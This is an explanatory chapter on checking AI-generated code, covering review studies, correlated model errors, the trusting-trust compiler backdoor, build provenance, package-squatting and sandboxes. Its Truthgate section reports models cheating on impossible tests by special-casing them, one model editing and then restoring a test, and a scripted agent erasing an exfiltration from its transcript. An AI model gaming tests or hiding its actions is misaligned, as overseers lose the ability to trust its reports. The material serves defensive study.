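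People can also be too confident in code they helped to produce. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which some participants had an early AI assistant for security-related programming tasks. Those participants wrote significantly less secure code than the others and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of the research, adds that certain prompting habits were associated with better security. The finding about code security is weak evidence about today's models, which are much stronger. The finding about overconfidence may still apply, because it concerns how people judge code they didn't write alone.

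*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help. The experiment found no loss of maintainability. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because code can be easy to change and still be insecure.

### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues also collected the most detailed field data on review, covering 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the shared code. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

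| Measure | Earlier level | Level by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. AI may not have caused all of this increase, because the whole company was changing at once and developers chose when to adopt the tools. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain.

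The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of people reviewing them to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. If the percentages in the table start from the same months as these totals, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier pull request, fell slightly. A sharp rise in reverts would have suggested that the company was shipping many faults serious enough for people to notice and undo, so the absence of such a rise is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

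Like Google's rollback figures, a revert rate leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. The unpacker's missing check for `..\` wouldn't affect the rate until an attacker exploited it and someone traced the damage to the change that caused it. Even then, the team might add the check in a new pull request, which wouldn't count as a revert. The rate can also fall while the number of reverts grows. In one of the analyses, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. And as fewer people read the code, fewer can notice which changes need reverting.

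He and colleagues partly addressed the problem of later repairs by looking at what developers did in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-authored pull request. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature. The data didn't link fixes to particular files, and the company may have used AI mostly for safer changes. The researchers conclude that they can't rule out undetected defects, outages or extra maintenance.

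### Other field data and surveys

Findings differ on whether AI-written changes take longer to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that agents may have received narrower tasks, which would explain some of the difference.

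Code that is merged faster can also get less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code had theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories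 that stayed active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%.

Surveys cover many more companies, but they record what people say they do, and the companies that pay for them often sell a remedy for the problems reported. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers who answered in October 2025. Reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, according to 38% of them, while 27% said it takes less. The report ends with a chapter promoting SonarQube, the company's code-checking tool. Sonar also says on its website that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. That doesn't show that the tool prevents outages, since more careful companies may be more likely to buy it.

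Press accounts made the Sonar result sound worse than it was. The headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* says nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. In the survey, 48% completely agreed that they always check it before committing it, and another 27% somewhat agreed. Someone who usually checks could reasonably have answered "somewhat agree".

*Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, November 2026) reports a TestMu AI survey in which 81% of respondents had merged AI-generated code they didn't fully understand, while 55% reviewed such code manually. TestMu AI, formerly LambdaTest, sells an AI platform for software testing (*TestMu Conference 2026*, press release, 2026). The 81% figure would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for human-written code, because programmers also merge colleagues' work without following every line.

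In a Flux survey reported in Help Net Security's *AI-generated code risks reach security, legal, and compliance teams* (2026), about a third of respondents said AI creates more problems in code, about a third said it creates fewer, and the rest saw no real change. Close to a third of engineering leaders said they couldn't keep up with what changed in their code from week to week.

### Whether anybody has to read the code

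Some programmers argue that reading is only one source of evidence and that people should stop relying on it. The blog post *Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It* (choutos, 2026) distinguishes reviewing code, which means reading it, from verifying it, which means confirming by any means that it is correct. Reading is slow, needs expertise and varies with the reader. At 400 lines an hour, an engineer responsible for 4,500 new lines a day would need more than 11 hours to read them. Automatic checks work the same way on every change, and choutos proposes combining several, including property-based tests, type checking, comparison with an older program and limits on what the code can access. Kleppmann expects easily produced proofs to have a similar effect.

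This argument is strongest against the kind of review that He and colleagues observed, in which people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. But an approval alone doesn't show that anyone understood the code, whereas a failed test at least identifies an input that someone can examine.

choutos expects too much of the checks, however. The post claims that if a set of tests catches every deliberate change in mutation testing, any code that passes those tests does what they describe and "nothing more". A different program can pass the same tests and also contain a backdoor that none of them triggers. To find it, the owner would have to repeat the mutation testing on the new program. The tests would probably fail to notice changes inside the backdoor, which would lead the owner to code that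 no test had exercised. Somebody would then have to read that code.

People on the other side of the dispute worry about what happens when nobody understands the software. The researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls the loss of understanding "cognitive and intent debt", because a team has to recover that understanding later to change or repair the program. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, uses the term "verification debt", according to ITPro. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, as He and colleagues note, so another kind of check that finds as many bugs may not fully replace it. In the Flux survey, just over 40% of organisations reported that junior developers were losing opportunities to learn.

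Responsibility is another reason to involve a person. If the unpacker exposes customers' files, someone has to explain what happened, decide whether to shut down the service and repair the fault, which a test suite can't do. But making a named person answerable doesn't give that person any evidence about the code, since an engineer who approves 50 changes a day without reading them is just as answerable as one who reads them all.

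He and colleagues consider it an open question how much a person must understand before code ships. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and track which code people no longer read. For the unpacker, the owner could read the code that decides where each file goes and rely on tests for the layout of the upload page. Automatic checks still require understanding, because somebody must judge whether the tests or the specification describe what the owner wants.

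### A second model as reviewer

The company studied by He and colleagues relied mainly on AI review to make up for a shortage of human reviewers. A model can read every change, and it doesn't get approval fatigue as people do after clicking "yes" too many times. It can also check more of the user's intent than tests can, though the Qwen team warns that a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge. In the Sonar survey, 55% of developers said their teams used AI for code review, but only 47% of those users rated it very or extremely effective.

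Black Duck, which sells software-security tools, surveyed 831 engineers and found that 86% wanted an AI to check AI-generated code and 84% wanted to keep a human involved, so at least 70% wanted both (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*).

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. More generally, if one misses a share p, the other misses a share q, and the correlation between their misses is ρ:

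P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The correlation ρ is 0 if one reviewer missing a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and 1 if they miss exactly the same flaws. If each reviewer misses 20% of flaws (p = q = 0.2) and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times the 4% for independent reviewers. After the first reviewer has missed a flaw, the second has a 60% chance of missing it too, instead of 20%.

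Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they work separately, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose half the flaws are easy and both reviewers always catch them, while each reviewer independently misses 40% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all flaws, and 8% (0.5 × 0.4²) get past both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound changes, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will object to 19% of sound changes. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will wrongly object to fewer changes between them, but the second will also catch fewer flaws that the first missed.

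### Programs that fail together

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software reliable with N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and accepts the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, two of three will rarely be wrong at once.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that programs written independently fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a missile-interception program without communicating. After each program had passed 200 tests, all of them ran on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence predicted, often because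 the programmers had made similar mistakes in the same difficult geometric calculations.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. On the million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, thin triangle, that circle can be much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

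Writing programs in different languages didn't reliably prevent them from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The failures in those 81 pairs have a correlation of 1, so when one program fails, the other can't correct it.

Voting still reduced the number of failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, and any group with at least two of them always has a correct majority. Those groups account for 10,296 of the 11,844, so most of the perfect results did not depend on faulty programs failing on different inputs. Of the other 7,000 groups, only about 22% never failed.

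The experiment used only one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming-contest problems with 12 models and also found that programs failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. The effect was stronger for unusual inputs, such as those of the largest size a problem allows, where a second opinion would be most useful. Choosing a different model reduced shared failures more than changing the programming language did, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

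In this experiment, voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Nogueira and colleagues calculate that this was only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. A second copy of the same model is therefore probably a poor reviewer for catching the first copy's mistakes.

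Studies outside programming also find that models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if they share a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also had more closely correlated errors, which may reduce the benefit of using two strong reviewers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The 0.77 figure can't be used as ρ in the formula for reviewers, because it measures correlation between errors in probability estimates, not between missed flaws.

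None of these measurements shows how often one model overlooks a flaw that another has written. Reviewing differs from writing, and a model may recognise an error that it would have made itself. Still, the results give the owner good reason not to assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's. That assumption is even less safe if someone planted the flaw, because text in a project file that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer, and a backdoor in a model will be present in every copy, including one used as the reviewer.

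Asad Khan, TestMu AI's chief executive, argues for checks that don't depend on the model that wrote the code. His company sells such checks, but the correlated failures support the general point. The owner could choose a reviewer from a different developer and give it the original request and the code, but not the agent's explanation of why the code is safe. The owner could also ask the reviewer for an archive that makes the unpacker write outside its folder. If the reviewer supplies one, the owner can test the attack in isolation without trusting either model. If it reports that no such archive exists, the owner still has to rely on the reviewer's judgment.

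## Records of where code came from

Suppose the second model was right and the unpacker's source code is sound. The server runs the compiled program, and anyone who controls the build can change that program without changing the source code the owner reviewed. The owner therefore also needs evidence that the program was built from that code.

### A backdoor that appears in no source code

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson showed that clean source code doesn't guarantee a clean program. His example was the C compiler, which is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next.

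A compiler can therefore retain something that its source code no longer contains. Suppose the developers of a C compiler want it to accept `\v` for the vertical tab character. They can't use `\v` in the compiler's own source, because the existing compiler would reject it, so they write the character's number, 11, and build a new compiler. That compiler accepts `\v`, so they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` and build again. The number is no longer in the source, but every compiler descended from this one still translates `\v` correctly.

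Thompson used the same trick to hide malicious code:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a second password of his choice.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler itself and inserted both additions whenever someone built a new one.
3. He built this altered compiler and installed it as the official one.
4. He removed both additions from the source.

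Anyone who then built the compiler from its clean source got another malicious compiler, because the installed one put the additions back. The login program's source was clean throughout. Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and noted that he could also have targeted another program that handles programs, or even a processor's microcode.

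### Building the same program twice

Most attackers would try something simpler, such as replacing the finished program on its way to the server. Reproducible builds help detect this. A build is reproducible if the same source code, build environment and instructions always produce the same file, bit for bit. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare the result with the program on the server.

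Many builds fail this test even though no one has tampered with them. Tools often write the current date into their output, and some process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers can fix this by using a date from the source code and sorting the files. By July 2017, more than 90% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, built reproducibly.

A matching rebuild is strong evidence that nobody altered the program after the build, but it is not evidence against Thompson's attack, because rebuilding with the same malicious compiler produces the same malicious program.

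### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler describes a way to detect Thompson's attack with a second compiler, an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source code and T another compiler for the same language. Write c(s, X) for the file that results from compiling s with X. The check has three steps:

1. Compile s with T, which gives B₁ = c(s, T).
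2. Compile s again with that result, which gives B₂ = c(s, B₁).
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁ will look nothing like A, because two compilers almost never translate a large program into the same machine code. But if both are honest translations of s, they must behave in the same way, and so produce the same output from the same input:

B₂ = c(s, B₁) = c(s, A) = A

The last equality holds if A's makers built A by compiling s with itself, which the owner can check beforehand. A malicious A would pass this check, since it reproduces itself along with its backdoor. But it would fail the full comparison, because neither T nor s contains the backdoor. The backdoor therefore can't get into B₁ or B₂, and B₂ will differ from A.

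Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), extends the method to compilers built by a different parent compiler. It contains a formal proof that, under stated assumptions, a match means the compiler and its source code correspond. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC and, according to the abstract, a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

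The assumptions are fairly demanding. T, the computers and the comparison tool must contain nothing that interferes with this particular check, although T may be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect the result. T must give the constructs in s the meaning that s requires. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. If B₂ and A differ, at least one assumption is false, but not necessarily the one about malice. Wheeler found that many organisations don't keep enough information to rebuild their own compilers exactly.

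A match doesn't show that the source code s is harmless. Somebody still has to read it, though that is far easier than reading machine code.

The method relies on two compilers being different, and Wheeler argues that it is not undermined by Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail together. Their programs had to agree on a million inputs, whereas here only one input matters, the compiler's source code. Two compilers could accidentally mistranslate it in the same way, but they are extremely unlikely to accidentally insert the same self-reproducing backdoor. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the owner can repeat the check with a third.

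### A language model as a compiler

LWN, a Linux news site, reports that the kernel developer Sasha Levin sees language models as the next generation of "fancy compiler". Programmers moved from writing machine instructions by hand to using higher-level languages, and he considers the models another step in that direction. If the comparison holds, people could review the request and ignore the generated code.

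In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Claude Code a 926-word specification of a simple coding agent, and it wrote one in Python. He then gave the same specification to the new agent, which wrote another working agent. He checked both by hand against the specification. He concludes that people should review and keep the specification, and treat the code as a build product that a model can regenerate at any time. He demonstrated this with only one short specification, and leaves open whether it would work for much longer ones.

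In an essay for Mechanical Orchard, a company that modernises mainframe software, a developer weighs the comparison with compilers without fully accepting it. The developer answers the objection that language models aren't deterministic by pointing out that some compilers aren't either. JavaScript engines, for example, may translate the same loop differently from one moment to the next. The developer thinks people trust compilers because compilers have worked for them many times and haven't done anything bad for a long while. On this basis, a colleague, Kate Spinney, proposed that she would stop reading a model's code once she had spent five hours on its earlier output without wanting to remove or massively change any of it. The developer still reads every line for now.

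Spinney's test is a sensible way to estimate how often a model makes honest mistakes, but Thompson's compiler would have passed it unless Spinney had happened to read the machine code of the login program or the compiler. Double-compiling also depends on determinism rather than past success, and the JavaScript example doesn't remove the difference between compilers and models. The engine's translations vary, but they should all do what the programmer's code specifies, whereas two runs of an agent can produce unpackers that treat the same archive differently.

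Fixing an agent's settings doesn't stop its output from varying between runs. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) used one version of Claude Code and started every call in an identical clean sandbox with identical settings, but reports that this was not enough to make the output deterministic in practice. Repeating the runs to measure the variation was too expensive, because each program cost between $460 and $1,780 to translate. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares the security of C++ code written by models and people, took three solutions from each model for each task, since a flaw in one sample might be absent from the next.

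The comparison would still fail if the model were perfectly deterministic. Double-compiling needs a second compiler for the same language, and C has a published definition that both compilers can follow. A request in English has no such definition, so if it doesn't mention archives that give one file two names, two models can both follow it faithfully and write programs that behave differently.

The owner can then only compare behaviour. Monperrus suggests giving a specification to two engineers or two independent models, and treating any visible difference between their programs as a sign that the specification is ambiguous. This is a form of differential testing and has the same limits. It is much weaker than comparing two files, because the owner would have to compare the two unpackers on every possible archive.

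Monperrus recognises a counterpart to Thompson's problem, in which a compromise in the model's weights, in the service that runs it or in the machine around it could pass silently into every program the model writes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes a related danger for agents that write their own successors, and reports that a contaminated agent wrote vulnerable code in later, neutral tasks. Monperrus recommends fixing the model version, generating code in a controlled environment and logging everything the agent does. These measures would help an investigator, but they wouldn't let the owner reproduce the code, because the output varies between runs.

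A simpler solution is to keep the code. The source no longer varies once the agent has written it, so the owner can review it, store it and build it reproducibly like anyone else's. Thompson's backdoor stayed hidden because it was in machine code, which few people read, whereas an agent's output is ordinary source code that its owner can read. Regenerating the code on demand loses this advantage, since each new version would need its own review and tests.

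### Signed records of a build

Few owners will rebuild every program they install, so they often rely on someone else's provenance, a record of who built an artifact, from which inputs and by which steps. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact that others can check. The SLSA standard, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades build records by how hard they are to falsify. SLSA's *Build* page sets out four levels:

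| Level | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of who built the program, by what process and from what main inputs | Release mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Tampering with the program after the build |
| L3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, other customers or someone with stolen credentials |

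An L1 record is "trivial to bypass or forge", according to SLSA, while forging an L3 record should be beyond most attackers. The L3 rule about the signing key is especially relevant to coding agents because they often write build scripts, and a script that could read the key might be able to sign a false record of its own build. The levels work only if somebody checks the signature and compares the record with what they expected. A valid signature on a program from a stranger's repository shows only that the program came from there.

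Version 1.2 of the SLSA standard added a Source Track, which covers how each version of the source code came about. The track's second level focuses on history and provenance, and its third on continuous enforcement of technical controls. The repository's owner decides what process to enforce. If it includes human approval, the record can show that somebody approved a change, but not that they read it.

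### Recording that an AI wrote the code

The Linux kernel project tried to record AI authorship and then agreed to stop. It published its rules with version 7.0 in spring 2026. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit a patch. A person has to review the code, add that line and take full responsibility. The project also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag, which originally included the tool's name and the model's version.

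In July, Christian Brauner proposed replacing the name and version with "LLM". Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Brauner's change for comment. It describes the name and version as free advertising for software companies with "little or no useful information". Another developer thought it was more important to record how much the AI had contributed, and offered sample labels ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner (2026), in *Re*, replied that the kernel should drop the general rule and let its subsystems set their own.

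The kernel's annual Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the tag on 8 October. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites LWN's count for the 7.3 development cycle, in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors hadn't read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash.

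So few people used the tag that its absence was almost worthless as evidence that a change was made without AI. If half of all changes had involved AI, about 44% of the untagged ones would have too.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that without some form of disclosure, reviewers would find it harder to filter out careless work. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that he expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they used. Developers at the summit suggested that contributors use the message accompanying a patch to explain how they made it. A human must still sign off. The kernel's developers have also added AI reviewers, and Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that they run several models on each patch to weed out false findings.

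Other projects have different rules. NetBSD, another operating system, has prohibited AI-generated code since 2024, and the computer maker System76 has banned it from its COSMIC desktop, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that the graphics project Mesa accepts generated code if the contributor understands it. A ban depends on honest disclosure just as much as a tag does. Torvalds said in January that people who submit careless AI-generated patches don't label them.

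### What a complete record adds

A harness could keep a better record than a contributor's tag by automatically logging the model version, the request, the files the agent read and the commands it ran. This would help most after something goes wrong. If researchers discovered that one version of a model often wrote vulnerable code, the code's owner could find everything that version had written. The kernel's original tag allowed this kind of search, but the search would have missed most of the code because so few people used the tag.

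The record also helps explain a fault. Suppose the unpacker accepts `photos/../../config`. The same faulty code could arise in three ways. If the owner asked the agent to reject names that begin with `../`, the request was wrong. If the owner asked it to reject names that lead outside the folder, the agent misread the request, and the owner should look for the same misreading elsewhere. If the agent had read a web page containing hidden instructions shortly before it wrote the check, the owner should suspect prompt injection.

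None of this makes the code correct. The unpacker could have an L3 attestation, a reproducible build and a complete log of the agent's work, all of them accurate, and still let `..\config` through on Windows. The signature would help ensure that customers received the program the owner released, including its flaw. To find the flaw, someone has to compare the program with a specification, but the record contains only the request.

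### Packages that don't exist

Checking where code came from does catch one common kind of error. Language models sometimes write code that depends on a library nobody has published. The agent might import a package called `safe-zip-paths`, for example, because the name resembles those of real packages in its training data. If no such package exists, the installation fails and the owner finds out at once.

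Models may repeatedly generate the same nonexistent package name, so an attacker can look for such names, register one on a public package site and upload malicious code under it. The next agent to generate that name will install the package without any error. Tests may not reveal the problem, because the attacker can make the package do the job its name suggests while also stealing passwords.

The owner can prevent this by having the harness refuse any package that isn't on an approved list, each with a fixed version and a known source. An invented name won't be on the list, whether or not an attacker has registered it. A rule that accepts any package with a valid signature is weaker, because the attacker can build the malicious package on a reputable platform and get a genuine attestation. The list doesn't help if an approved package is flawed, or if whoever maintains the list adds new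 names just because an agent asks for them.

### Checking an agent against a record it can't edit

Records can also be used to check what an agent reports about its own work, as long as the agent can't alter them. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a series of experiments on this, most of them with Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models. Ghosh published the hypotheses and analysis plans before the paid runs, and reports several predictions that failed.

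In the main experiments, the agent worked in a sandbox without a network connection. A program on the host computer, outside the sandbox, signed a record of every tool call. The host also counted attempts to use the network. After the agent finished, the host copied its files and ran hidden tests on the copy. Anyone with the evidence files can recompute each verdict and check that it matches the signed one.

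The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, compared with 5 of 180 for the stronger Opus 5.5 and 2 of 120 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. All 39 of Sonnet's passes were on the 90 tasks with a single wrong test. The other 90 had tests that contradicted each other. Whenever any of the models cheated, it did so by adding a special case to the code to satisfy the wrong test.

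Ghosh then added a notice to Sonnet's instructions and gave it 60 of the single-error tasks again:

| Notice added to the instructions | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

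Sonnet's success on the ordinary versions of 30 tasks barely changed, which rules out a large loss but not a small one. The most effective notice didn't mention an observer, which Ghosh counts as evidence that the notices didn't work through fear of a specific detector. But we can't tell from the data whether they worked by reminding Sonnet of the rule or by making it expect to be caught. In 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh examined across the three models, the agent wrote the special case in its first attempt, before running any test, so a warning after repeated failures would have come too late in those cases.

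A notice about recording might only move the cheating to places that seem unrecorded. To test this, Ghosh gave Sonnet an extra command-line tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the notice, and did not use the supposedly unrecorded tool for any of the four cheats. The experiment was large enough to rule out a return to the original rate of cheating, but could easily have missed a smaller shift.

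Across 52 cheats, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned their special cases unprompted. When Ghosh asked for a final report on what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know, they disclosed the special case every time, as did Haiku in its three cheats. Asking an agent about its work can therefore add evidence when it has knowingly taken a shortcut, but not when it has made an honest mistake.

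This candour made the signed record less useful for catching cheats than Ghosh had expected. A language model acting as judge caught all 55 from the final reports alone, while a set of fixed rules applied to the record caught 27. The record did reveal changes that left no trace in the final files. In three runs, Sonnet changed the impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests and then restored the original.

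An agent that tried to hide its actions would be a harder case. Ghosh demonstrated this with a scripted agent that read a fake password, sent it out and then deleted both steps from a transcript it could edit. A simple keyword-based judge reading the transcript missed both steps, but the signed record still contained them. Sonnet never altered its transcript in 40 runs with a similar opportunity, so the true rate of tampering in that setting is probably below 9%. Ghosh recommends giving the signed record to a judge rather than replacing the judge with fixed rules.

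All the tasks in the main experiments were single functions, the models came from one developer, and Ghosh measured the effect of the notices only on Sonnet. The judge was also Sonnet, so it may share weaknesses with the agents it judged. Anthropic's interface didn't return the models' reasoning, so it is hard to tell how often they recognised a test. Only one of 570 transcripts from runs without a notice contained a remark about being tested. The guarantee depends on the host and the signing program, and the published evidence can't prove to an outsider that the signing keys never left the host.

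## Sandboxes and restricted permissions

The owner of an agent can limit in advance what it can do, whereas a record of its actions helps only after it has acted. These limits work even if nobody understands the model. For example, an agent without access to the customer database can't delete it, whether it misread the request or set out to do damage.

### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) asks how someone can run another person's program on private data without the program leaking it. Suppose a company runs its payroll through a hired program. The company can stop the program from saving files or sending messages, but the program could still encode a few salaries in the amount of the supplier's bill. The program could also speed up and slow down in a pattern that another program on the same computer can measure. Lampson called this last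 kind of route a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information.

A program is much easier to confine if it can't call other programs. If it can, everything it calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well. This rule matters for coding agents, which constantly call compilers, test tools and package services.

Two years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access that the job requires. To write the unpacker, an agent needs to read and change the project's code and run its tests. It doesn't need the website's live settings, the customers' uploads or, usually, the internet. Without access to those, the worst it can do directly is ruin the project's code, which the owner can restore from a backup.

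### Claude Code's sandbox

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warns that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Nearly every request is harmless, so approving without reading nearly always turns out well. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and an agent makes 50 a day, the user will see a harmful one about once every 20 working days. Even reading the request may not help, because a command that runs a script looks the same whatever the script contains.

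The sandbox that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 replaces most of these requests with limits set in advance. Commands can read and write files in the project folder but can't change files outside it. All their internet traffic must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The operating system enforces both limits on commands and any programs they start.

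Each limit depends on the other. Without the network limit, an agent misled by a prompt injection could send the user's secret keys to an attacker. Without the file limit, it could change a script or settings file used outside the sandbox and gain unrestricted network access that way.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. A user who used to get 50 prompts a day would now get 8, and would probably read them more carefully. But the figure comes from the developer and measures interruptions, not safety. Switching off all prompts without adding a sandbox would reduce interruptions even further without making the agent safer. A measure of safety would have to count the harmful actions that the sandbox blocked, or the harmful requests that users still approved.

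The 2025 announcement says that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". But Anthropic's current documentation says that isolation reduces the impact of a breach without eliminating the risk, since an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and an agent that can write to the project can change its code. The built-in sandbox covers only the commands that Claude runs, while Claude's file-editing tools and any add-ons work directly on the user's computer. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate program called the sandbox runtime.

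If the runtime's settings file is missing, the runtime starts anyway with strict defaults, so the documentation warns users that a clean start doesn't prove their own settings loaded. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files at launch and doesn't add files that the session creates later, so Anthropic advises users to review those files after an unattended run.

The harness itself can also contain flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, confirmed two vulnerabilities in Claude Code that could take effect before users had decided whether to trust a project. Both have since been patched. At a hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The contest's rules excluded attacks that needed the permission checks switched off.

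### What the agent shares with the computer

Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host computer the agent's programs still use. The most important shared part is often the kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files, reserves memory and sends data for every other program.

| Method | What the agent's programs share with the host |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox, as in Claude Code | The kernel, plus the computer's own files and programs within set limits |
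| Container | The kernel, but not the file system |
| Container with gVisor | Much less of the kernel, because a substitute kernel handles the programs' requests first |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines, but not the kernel |

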